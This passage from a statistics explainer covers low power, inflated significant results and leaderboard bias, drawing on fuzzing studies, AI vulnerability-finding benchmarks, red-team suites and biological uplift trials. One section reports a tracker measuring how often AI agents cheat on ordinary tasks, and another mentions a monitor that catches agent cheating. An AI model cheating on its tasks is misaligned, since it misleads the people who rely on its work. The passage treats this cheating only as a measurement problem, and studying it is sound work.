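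Counting crashes instead of bugs is a bigger problem, because thousands of inputs can trigger the same bug. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs for the program cxxfilt that AFL had classed as unique, and ran them on successive later versions to see which fix stopped each crash. Nine bugs caused nearly all of the crashes. The p-value for AFLFast's lead was 10⁻¹⁰ when they counted crashes and 0.066 when they counted bugs.

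Schloegel and colleagues also re-examined eight published fuzzers. Little of what they found comes from having too few runs:

| Fuzzer | Result of the re-examination | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | Found three bugs to AFL's four, despite many more "unique" crashes | Crash counts; an undisclosed memory limit on one program |
| SoFi | Developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities claimed in major browser engines | Invalid bugs |
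| DARWIN | Had the best coverage on 4 of 18 programs, against 15 of 19 in the paper | Small effect; unsuitable baselines |
| FuzzJIT | Covered 2% to 12% less code than its rival, instead of 16% to 33% more | Probably an outdated rival version |
| EcoFuzz | Found more "paths" but generally covered less code | Unusual metric |
| PolyFuzz | Its published starting files covered 814 code edges, a rival's 218 | Unequal starting files |
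| Firm-AFL | Crash results only partly reproduced | Incomplete code; older baseline |
| FishFuzz | Lead on one program fell from 8.4% to 1.7% | Coverage measured in its own favour |

PolyFuzz's developers replied that the original evaluation had given all the fuzzers the same starting files. Power matters most for DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary method to choose how to alter inputs. Its average coverage was only 1.73% above AFL's. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced the evolutionary method with random choice, they found no significant difference. This undermines the claim that the evolutionary method caused the gain, but their test could also have missed a small benefit. The eight papers had already caught the reviewers' attention, so they can't show how common such faults are.

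The choice of programs also limits what a comparison can show. The 150 papers tested 753 different programs, and 76% appeared in only one paper. Paaßen and colleagues found that even random subsets of 35 of their programs could produce a substantially different ranking from the full set. More runs on the same programs don't fix this, just as having a language model answer the same benchmark questions repeatedly doesn't replace adding new ones.

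### AI agents that look for vulnerabilities

AI agents now do some of the same work as fuzzers, by reading code, trying attacks and writing inputs that trigger bugs. Evaluations of these agents usually include many tasks but run each one only a few times. According to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), benchmarks typically report a single run or an average, which hides how much an agent's results vary.

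When researchers have repeated runs, the results have varied considerably. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) asked an agent to reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel, twice under identical settings. The agent reproduced 56 bugs in the first run and 52 in the second. Eleven were reproduced only in the first run and seven only in the second, so the outcome differed on 18% of the bugs. If two different agents' results differed that often, the sample-size formula for paired tests implies that one run of each could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points or more.

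*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps under several conditions and ran each of the 250 combinations twice. The attack worked in both runs for 47 combinations and in only one run for another 30. The top agent succeeded on 19 of its 50 combinations and the runner-up on 18. McNemar's test found no significant difference between agents adjacent in the ranking, and after a Bonferroni correction only the best and worst agents differed significantly. The benchmark counts a combination as a success if either run succeeds, which gives an overall rate of 31%, compared with 25% for an average single run, so scores based on one attempt and on two are not comparable.

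Cost is a major reason for so few runs. A fuzzer needs only processor time, but an agent makes paid calls to a language model at every step. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, reports that a full evaluation costs about $3,000 even with extended reasoning turned off, and offers a random subset of 300 tasks for smaller budgets. Thirty full evaluations would cost about $90,000. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which also requires agents to repair the bugs, caps each run at $10 and 90 minutes. Even so, one pass by one agent through its initial 615 tasks could cost up to $6,150 and take more than 900 hours.

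Checking the results can also take a lot of work. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each model and prompt three times, and two researchers read every report the agents produced. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a tool that audits other AI agents for security flaws, measured variation between runs on only one of five targets. Five repeats on that target found seven or eight vulnerabilities each, but all five reused the same map of the target, so they didn't measure variation in how the tool builds that map.

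*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) recommends at least five runs per model. It derives this figure from the averages in the papers it reviewed, so the figure reflects common practice rather than statistical power. When an agent either breaks into a single target or doesn't, Fisher's exact test is the usual way to compare two success rates. With five runs each, the difference is significant only if it is at least as extreme as five successes against one, or four against none.

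Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times against one deliberately insecure server. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, though cost and time determined the number of runs, not a power calculation. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85. But an outage at Claude's provider cut short all 39 of its failed runs, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is the better attacker.

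Running each task only a few times does less harm when there are many tasks. CyberGym has 1,507, so the standard error of a single score is at most 1.3 points if the tasks are independent. But large benchmarks can have the same problem as crash counts. CyberGym gives credit for an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one, even if the crash comes from a different bug than the one being tested. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) checked the 1,286 passes in one complete run and found that 89 had hit the wrong bug and another 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Removing all 99 lowered the score from 85.3% to 78.8%, a correction several times larger than the standard error.

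## When a safety test is too small to find a problem

In safety testing, the welcome result is often that the model gave no harmful answers, that the new version was no worse than the old one, or that access to the model didn't help anyone do something dangerous. Small tests make these results easier to get, whereas in the earlier comparisons they made it harder for a team with a new model or fuzzer to establish the difference it hoped to find. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of hostile prompts, 37% of tests with 100 independent prompts will find no harmful answers, and so will 82% of tests with 20.

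The usual 80% power target is poorly suited to safety testing because it is based on the assumption that a false positive is more serious than a missed effect. In a safety test, a missed effect can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while a false positive may only cause a delay.

### Detecting a change in the harm rate

Red-team suites are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how likely eight of these suites were to detect a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This probability, called power, was 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. Reaching 80% power would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

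On average, AdvBench would provoke only about five harmful answers from the older model and two or three from the safer one. If the older model gave five, the safer one would have to give none for a one-sided exact test to find a significant difference. Likewise, if an update doubled a model's harm rate from 0.5% to 1%, AdvBench would miss the increase more than three times in four.

Kaur assumed the 1% harm rate because published estimates for leading models are sparse. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the eight suites had adequate power. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite, so the percentages describe sample sizes, not the quality of the suites. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

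Kaur's calculation also treats the two models' results as independent, although both models can answer the same prompts. Pairing the results by prompt helps most if every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the older one. Even then, a one-sided test needs about 1,200 prompts for 80% power, according to the formula for paired comparisons.

### What zero failures can rule out

Kaur distinguishes between comparing two models and putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. A test suite can be too small for the comparison but large enough for the upper bound.

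If the true harm rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 400 prompts and no failures, the upper bound is 0.75%. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table compares the two uses for three sizes of test:

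| Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after zero failures | Chance of zero failures if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (HarmBench) | 18.7% | 0.75% | 67% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 22.6% | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench's size) | 59.3% | 0.14% | 12% |

A test of 520 prompts with no failures is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass without a failure only 0.5% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5% would do so only 7% of the time. Most comparisons between the two models would therefore depend on a few failures from each.

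Detecting rare harms requires far larger tests. To keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Kaur argues that below some rate, improving the attack is better than adding prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results, none of them harmful, to distinguish harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally well.

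The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. To interpret a failed campaign, a reader also needs to know how often the same method succeeds against a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports this rate.

### Related prompts and missed failures

The 3/n bound is too low when prompts resemble one another. Red-team suites often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

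Suppose 400 prompts consist of 16 groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 3.4, so the 400 prompts are equivalent to about 118 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.75% to about 2.5%. Kaur calls this method rough and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from group to group. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.5%. If all the prompts in a group always had the same result, there would be only 16 independent observations and the bound would be 17%.

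Sampling several responses to each prompt can also make it unclear whether a rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. A reader can't calculate the rate users would experience without the number of harmful responses among all 1,640.

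The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to detect cheating by AI agents, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, a run with no detected failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(0.8n), or 0.94% for 400 independent prompts. Even with perfect grading, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and real attackers can choose different ones.

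### Trials of AI assistance

Some safety studies test people instead of models. They randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with everyone else's. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered written questions about stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 points for students.

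Neither increase was significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. In a safety study, such a correction makes a real danger easier to miss. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons. With 25 people on each side, a single one-sided test would detect an effect of half a standard deviation a little over half the time, but only about 8% of the time after a correction for 50 tests.

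OpenAI summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift". The observed increase was mild, but "at most" is a claim about how large the true increase could be, which depends on the upper end of a confidence interval. Elsewhere, OpenAI more carefully says that the trial could detect only very large effects, that GPT-4 may help experts find information, and that missed effects may be much more harmful than false alarms in this kind of study. It also had an unusual reason to keep the trial small, since every additional participant would learn more about biological threats.

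*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. Only 4 of the 77 people who could use language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

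The researchers had expected completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8% and chose a sample large enough to detect that difference with 90% power. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. With five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models doing anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The abstract nevertheless states that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The discussion says that the trial was underpowered and that the low completion rates limit what can be concluded from it.

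Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues also chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. With it, they estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main comparison because it uses more of the data, but it depends on an assumption about how similar the tasks are.

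### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent or small. To claim that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher can use an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out an effect at least as large as the margin, and the other does the same for effects in the opposite direction. If both tests are significant, the researcher can claim that the true effect lies within the margin. Checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin gives the same result.

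Safety researchers often need to know only whether a new model is less safe than the old one, because a safer model isn't a problem. They can then use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the new model could be worse by more than a set margin. Low power makes this test harder for the developer to pass, since a small sample gives a wide confidence interval that will probably extend past the margin.

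Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit from language models, not to show equivalence. If they had set the equivalence margin at a doubling of the completion rate, the trial couldn't have ruled out a doubling, because the 90% interval would reach a ratio of about 2.2, even though the language-model group did slightly worse.

Equivalence tests can require large samples. Suppose two models both have a harm rate of 1%, and a developer wants to show that the new one is less than half a percentage point worse. Under the same assumptions as Kaur's calculation, the developer would need about 4,900 prompts per model for 80% power.

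The main difficulty is choosing the margin. OpenAI said after its trial that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. A developer could choose a margin wide enough for almost any model to pass, so the claim is more credible if someone else sets the margin before the test. If the outcome is a catastrophe, even a small increase in its probability may matter, and that increase may be too small for any affordable trial to rule out.

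### How much 25 scenarios can show

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the test covers 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant of a scenario.

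If a scenario has only five runs, one instance of cheating gives it a rate of 20% and adds 0.8 points to the average across all 25 scenarios. Astra's score of 0.8% could therefore come from a single run. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 1.1%, but the 0.3-point difference is less than one such run would add. (Some scenarios must have more than five runs, because 1.1 is not a multiple of 0.8.) The average also doesn't show whether an agent that scores 4.1% nearly always cheats in one scenario and almost never in the other 24, or cheats occasionally in many of them.

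For claims about other tasks, the sample size is at most 25, however many times Gray Swan repeats each scenario. It is smaller if scenarios in the same environment tend to have similar results. Even if an agent cheated in none of the 25 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat is 11%. A score of 0.8% is therefore weak evidence that an agent cheats less than 1% of the time on ordinary work.

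The 3.3-point gap between Astra and the two Anthropic models is also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the gap is about two standard errors before allowing for any uncertainty in Astra's score. A paired analysis of the 25 scenarios could give a clearer answer. The largest gap in the ranking is clear without one, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and the standard error of an average over 25 independent scenarios can't be much more than 10 points.

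## Why significant results from small tests are exaggerated

In the running example, A is truly 1 point better than B, but only a measured lead of at least 2.8 points is significant, so every significant win for A overstates its advantage. Statisticians call selecting only significant results the significance filter, and the resulting overestimate is one form of the winner's curse. The average overestimate depends on the test's power.

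### Calculating the exaggeration

Let δ be the true difference divided by its standard error, which is 1/1.41, or 0.71, in the running example. The observed difference divided by its standard error, z, then follows a normal distribution with mean δ and variance 1. A result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the power is the sum of the two tails:

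power = Φ(δ − 1.96) + Φ(−δ − 1.96)

When δ is positive, the results in the lower tail point in the wrong direction. The probability of a sign error, or Type S error, is their share of all significant results:

sign error = Φ(−δ − 1.96)/power

The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant results, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. If φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, the upper tail contributes φ(1.96 − δ) + δΦ(δ − 1.96) to the average size, and the lower tail contributes φ(1.96 + δ) − δΦ(−δ − 1.96). Adding the two and dividing by both the power and δ gives

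exaggeration ratio = [φ(1.96 − δ) + φ(1.96 + δ)]/(δ × power) + 1 − 2 × sign error

In the running example, the exaggeration ratio is 3.4 and the probability of a sign error is 3.5%. Out of 1,000 such tests, about 105 would show A significantly better, by an average of 3.4 points. About four would show B significantly better, by an average of 3.2 points, and the other 891 would show no significant difference.

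The table shows how the distortion shrinks as the test in the running example gets larger. The true gap is 1 point, so the exaggeration ratio equals the average significant gap in points.

| Power | δ | Questions | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.25 | 60 | 9.5 | 24% |
| 11% | 0.71 | 500 | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1,240 | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 1.71 | 2,900 | 1.6 | 0.03% |
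| 50% | 1.96 | 3,800 | 1.4 | 0.01% |
| 80% | 2.80 | 7,800 | 1.12 | 0.0001% |

The top row is only a rough guide to a real 60-question test, in which the models would disagree on about six questions. Sign errors are a concern only when power is around 10% or lower, but exaggeration persists at much higher power. At 50% power, significant results are still 40% too large on average.

Earlier researchers had shown by simulation that exaggeration is worse when power is low, and van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved it in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. They also proved that if power is 50% or less, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the running example, only 74% of these intervals contain it.

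A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the significant results in the running example average about 4.8 points instead of 3.4. The correction still limits false positives, but the estimates that remain significant are less accurate.

### A study with 6% power

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes that researchers calculate the exaggeration ratio and the risk of a sign error both before and after a study. One of its examples is a psychology paper on the 2012 US presidential election, which reported that voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). That p-value implies a standard error of about 8.1 points, so only a difference of about 16 points or more could have been significant.

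Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points to be at the upper end of what was plausible, partly because Barack Obama's support had varied by only 7 points in the polls during the whole campaign. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. Significant estimates from such a study would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign. (The 9.7 comes from a simulation. The formula above gives 9.5.)

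The estimated exaggeration depends heavily on the assumed true effect. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. If the true difference were 1 point, significant results from such a survey would be about 8 times too large on average. They would be 25 times too large if it were 0.3 points, and 77 times if it were 0.1 points. Gelman and Carlin based these assumed differences on research into sex ratios at birth, where differences are usually around 1 point or less. For a new kind of AI system there may be no such research, and a sceptic can make any finding look exaggerated by assuming a small enough effect.

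Partly for this reason, some statisticians prefer other measures. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues, recommends reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In the running example this is 2.8 points, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about the true gap. The paper also recommends replacing sign errors with a test of whether the effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (Lakens, 2025), which includes a reply by Gelman, Lakens and Gelman disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is, but neither disputes that selecting significant results inflates estimates.

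### From neuroscience to machine learning

The problem became widely known through neuroscience. In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues examined 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses and estimated their median power at 21%. By the formula above, a significant result from a study with that much power exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 2.2. Button and colleagues also pointed out that low power makes a significant result less likely to reflect a real effect. Low-powered tests detect fewer real effects, so false positives make up a larger share of their significant results.

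Card and colleagues applied the argument to natural language processing in 2020. In their example, with a 500-question test and a true gap of 2 points, they estimated an exaggeration ratio of 1.9, so a typical significant gap would be nearly 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the ratio fell to 1.1. They estimated these ratios by extending their power simulation to average the gaps in the simulated tests that came out significant. They advise scepticism about whether a significant improvement on a benchmark as small as MRPC would carry over to new data.

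Fuzzing comparisons have the same problem. With 10 runs of each fuzzer, a result in favour of the new fuzzer is significant only if Â12, the share of pairs of runs in which it beats the old one, is at least 0.77. If the true share is 0.64, every significant result in its favour overstates its advantage.

Many machine-learning and fuzzing papers report no significance test, but their results can still be exaggerated. Suppose a team publishes its comparison only when its new model, A, is ahead by any amount. In the running example, A would be ahead in about 76% of tests, and its average published lead would be 1.6 points. This is less than the 3.4-point average for significant results, because fewer tests are left out, but it is still well above the true lead of 1 point.

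### Planning the next test

An inflated estimate can also make the next study too small. Suppose a second team reads that A beat B by 3.4 points and wants an 80% chance of confirming the result. With 10% disagreement, the sample-size formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.034²)/0.034² ≈ 670 questions

Since the true gap is 1 point, a test with 670 questions has only 13% power, and the team would need about 7,800 questions to detect the gap reliably. The second test will probably not find a significant difference, and readers may conclude that A's advantage was never real. If it does find one, the measured gap will average about 3 points, which will seem to confirm the first estimate.

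*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes the same sequence in medicine. A small trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, so researchers decide that 500 patients will be enough for a larger trial. The drug actually cuts the rate by 8%, and the larger trial finds no significant effect because the researchers chose its size using an estimate that was too high.

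Gelman and Carlin call this a vicious circle, because a small study's exaggerated estimate makes its own sample size look adequate. They recommend basing the calculation on outside evidence about the likely effect and trying a range of values. Published estimates are an imperfect guide, since many of them were also selected for statistical significance. Another common approach is to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice. This is a sensible way to decide what a test should be able to detect, but if the true effect is smaller, the test will have less power than planned.

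### Power calculated from the result

A test with 11% power still gives a significant result 11% of the time, and nothing in that result distinguishes it from one produced by a test with high power. Some researchers are therefore wrong to assume that a significant result shows the test was large enough. A significant estimate from a low-power test is also more likely to be badly exaggerated, so it is a mistake, as Gelman and Carlin explain, to find it especially impressive.

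Researchers sometimes try to check a finished study's power by treating the observed effect as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, argued that this practice is fundamentally flawed. In the power formula, it amounts to replacing δ with the observed z. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of "observed power":

| p-value | Observed power |
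|---|---|
| 0.16 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 80% |

Every significant result therefore has an observed power of at least 50%, whatever the true power is. A's average significant win of 3.4 points gives an observed power of about 67%, but the true power is 11%. Even when there is no effect, significant results have an average observed power of about 62%, according to *The Abuse of Effect Sizes*, a 2026 post on the statistics blog Replicability-Index.

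Calculating observed power is no more helpful for non-significant results. Researchers often use it to argue that a test had enough power to find an effect, so finding none is good evidence that none exists. But as Hoenig and Heisey pointed out, the non-significant results with the highest observed power are those closest to significance, so this argument treats the results that most suggest an effect as the best evidence against one.

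Researchers can still calculate power after a study, provided they don't take the assumed effect from the study's own estimate. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis* (2017), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of a small experiment with an estimate of 42 and a standard error of 20, and advises against assuming a true effect of 42, or even 22. *The Abuse of Effect Sizes* adds that if the observed effect is too unreliable for a power calculation, readers should be equally wary of it as an estimate of the effect, yet journals routinely ask researchers to report it as one.

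### Correcting the estimate by shrinkage

Dividing a particular estimate by the exaggeration ratio doesn't correct it, because the ratio is an average over all significant results and depends on the unknown true effect. A better approach is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on how noisy the test is and how large true effects usually are. The empirical-Bayes version estimates the usual size of true effects from earlier results.

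Suppose a team has made many earlier comparisons between pairs of models on 500-question tests like the one in the running example, and has kept every result. The adjustment then takes three steps:

1. Square the observed gaps and average them. Suppose the answer is 3.0 squared points.
2. Subtract the variance due to chance, which is 1.41², or 2.0. The remaining 1.0 is the variance of the true gaps around zero, so their standard deviation is 1 point.
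3. Multiply the new estimate by the true variance's share of the total, 1.0/(1.0 + 2.0), or one-third.

A's measured lead of 3.4 points shrinks to an estimated 1.1 points. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for A's true lead runs from about −0.5 to 2.7 points, so B could still be slightly better even though A's win was statistically significant.

The result depends on how much the true gaps are assumed to vary. If they had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same lead would shrink only to 2.3 points. If they had a standard deviation of half a point, it would shrink to 0.4. Shrinkage also underestimates unusually large effects. If A were truly 4 points better, its shrunken lead would average only 1.3 points. Van Zwet and Cator show that the method removes the winner's curse on average across a field if the assumed distribution of true effects is right.

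*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) applied this approach to 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. It estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect its treatment's true effect, which would give an exaggeration ratio of 2.9. A result that only just reaches significance is typically about 1.7 times too large. This ratio is lower than 2.9 because trials with more power produce more of the significant results.

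Most medical trials aim for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, but many treatments turn out to have smaller effects. These figures therefore don't mean that the researchers planned their trials badly.

The distribution of effects that van Zwet and colleagues estimated would shrink the 3.4-point lead to about 2.3 points, twice the figure from the team's own records. Van Zwet and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians will object to treating a new trial as one more draw from a database of very different trials. The objection is even stronger for a comparison of language models, so a developer would do better to use earlier comparisons of similar models.

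Those earlier results must not themselves have been selected for significance. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers and found a striking shortage of z-values between −2 and 2. A distribution estimated from such results would overstate true effects and shrink new estimates too little. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for comparing two versions of a product, warns that a poorly calibrated distribution can leave most of the exaggeration in place, and that one biased upwards can make it worse.

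### If every result is published

This exaggeration comes from selecting results, so publishing all of them should remove it. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) also attributes the exaggeration to selective attention, not to significance testing or p-values. In the running example, the exaggeration disappears when all results are included. The 89% of tests that find no significant difference have an average gap of 0.7 points in A's favour. Averaging them with the significant results, and counting wins for B as negative, gives exactly 1 point.

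This is a good reason to publish every result, but doing so corrects only the average of all the tests. The exaggeration can return if readers look only at the significant results, journalists report only those, or companies act only on them. Publishing everything also doesn't make any single small test more precise. One 500-question comparison still has a standard error of 1.4 points.

Even a table that includes every comparison can exaggerate the gap between models if it reports how far the higher-scoring model is ahead. In the running example, B scores higher in about a quarter of the tests, and counting those gaps as positive raises the average lead from 1 point to 1.4. This effect is modest with two models but grows when a leaderboard picks the highest of many scores.

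## Why the top score on a leaderboard is too high

Suppose ten models each have a long-run accuracy of 80%, and a leaderboard ranks them by their scores on 500 questions. Each model's score is unbiased, meaning it would average 80% over many such tests. But the top score would average more than 80%, because the model that comes first is usually one that had good luck. This happens without any significance test, and even if everyone is honest and publishes every result.

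### The highest of ten scores

The standard error of each score is 1.8 points. The top score is below a given level only if all ten scores are. If the models' errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that all ten scores are less than x standard errors above 80% is Φ(x)¹⁰. This chance is one-half when x is 1.50, so half of all such tests have a top score at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess is

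∫ x × 10 × Φ(x)⁹ × φ(x) dx ≈ 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points.

The leaderboard would therefore typically show a winner at about 82.8%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

In practice, the models usually answer the same questions, which makes the excess smaller, because only the part of the error that the models don't share affects the ranking. If each pair of models disagrees on 10% of the questions, as in the running example, the standard error of the difference between two models is 1.4 points. Each model's own share of that is 1.4/√2, or 1.0 point, so the winner of ten is about 1.5 points too high instead of 2.8. The excess grows with the number of models, but more and more slowly:

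| Equally good models | Excess of the top score, independent errors | Excess, same questions and 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The top score still tends to be too high for a reader who cares only about those particular questions, because scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If ten equally good coding agents each ran once with that much variation, the top score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

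*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest of several unbiased scores is never an underestimate on average, even when the models aren't equally good. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best model, and its true score is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its measured score minus its true score, is therefore at least as large as the best model's. The best model's error averages zero because nobody picked that model for its measured score, so the winner's average error must be zero or more.

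The top score is inflated most when the models are equally good. Smith and Winkler named this inflation the optimizer's curse. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) calculates its size for three options with independent errors and evenly spaced true values. It is 0.85 standard errors if the options are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. (The original paper gave much lower figures for unequal options, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a mistake in the simulation.) Selection adds little to the score of a model far ahead of its rivals, but many leaderboards have several models within a point or two of the top.

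### Estimating the bias from one leaderboard

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, extend this reasoning from the winner to every position on a leaderboard. (SOTA stands for "state of the art".) They define the rank-induced bias at position k as

b(k) = average of (measured score − true score) for whichever model finishes in position k.

With ten equally good models that disagree on 10% of the questions, the first-place score is on average about 1.5 points too high, the second-place score about 1.0 point too high, and the last-place score about 1.5 points too low. The leaderboard would on average show a half-point lead for the winner and a 3-point spread from top to bottom, even though there are no real differences between the models.

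Nobody knows the true scores on a real leaderboard, so the bias has to be estimated. A bootstrap seems suited to this. It treats the benchmark's tasks as the whole population, draws new sets of tasks from them, and ranks the models again on each set. Each model's true score in this artificial population is known, because it is the model's score on the full benchmark.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, underestimates how much luck contributed to first place when models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two equally good models finish 1.4 points (one standard error of the difference) apart by luck. The differences in the resamples center on this gap, so the lucky model wins about 84% of them, though it would win only half the time on new tasks. A larger benchmark doesn't fix this, because the accidental gaps and the noise in the resamples shrink at the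 same rate.

Xu and colleagues use an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only m of the N tasks. Smaller resamples are noisier, so accidental gaps have less influence on who wins them, while large real gaps still show. The steps are:

1. Make a table with one row for each task and one column for each model, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rank the models by their average scores.
2. Draw m rows at random, with replacement. Xu and colleagues set m to N to the power 0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 tasks. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between models that attempt the same tasks.
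3. Rank the models again on the resample. For each position, take the resample score of the model that finished there and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
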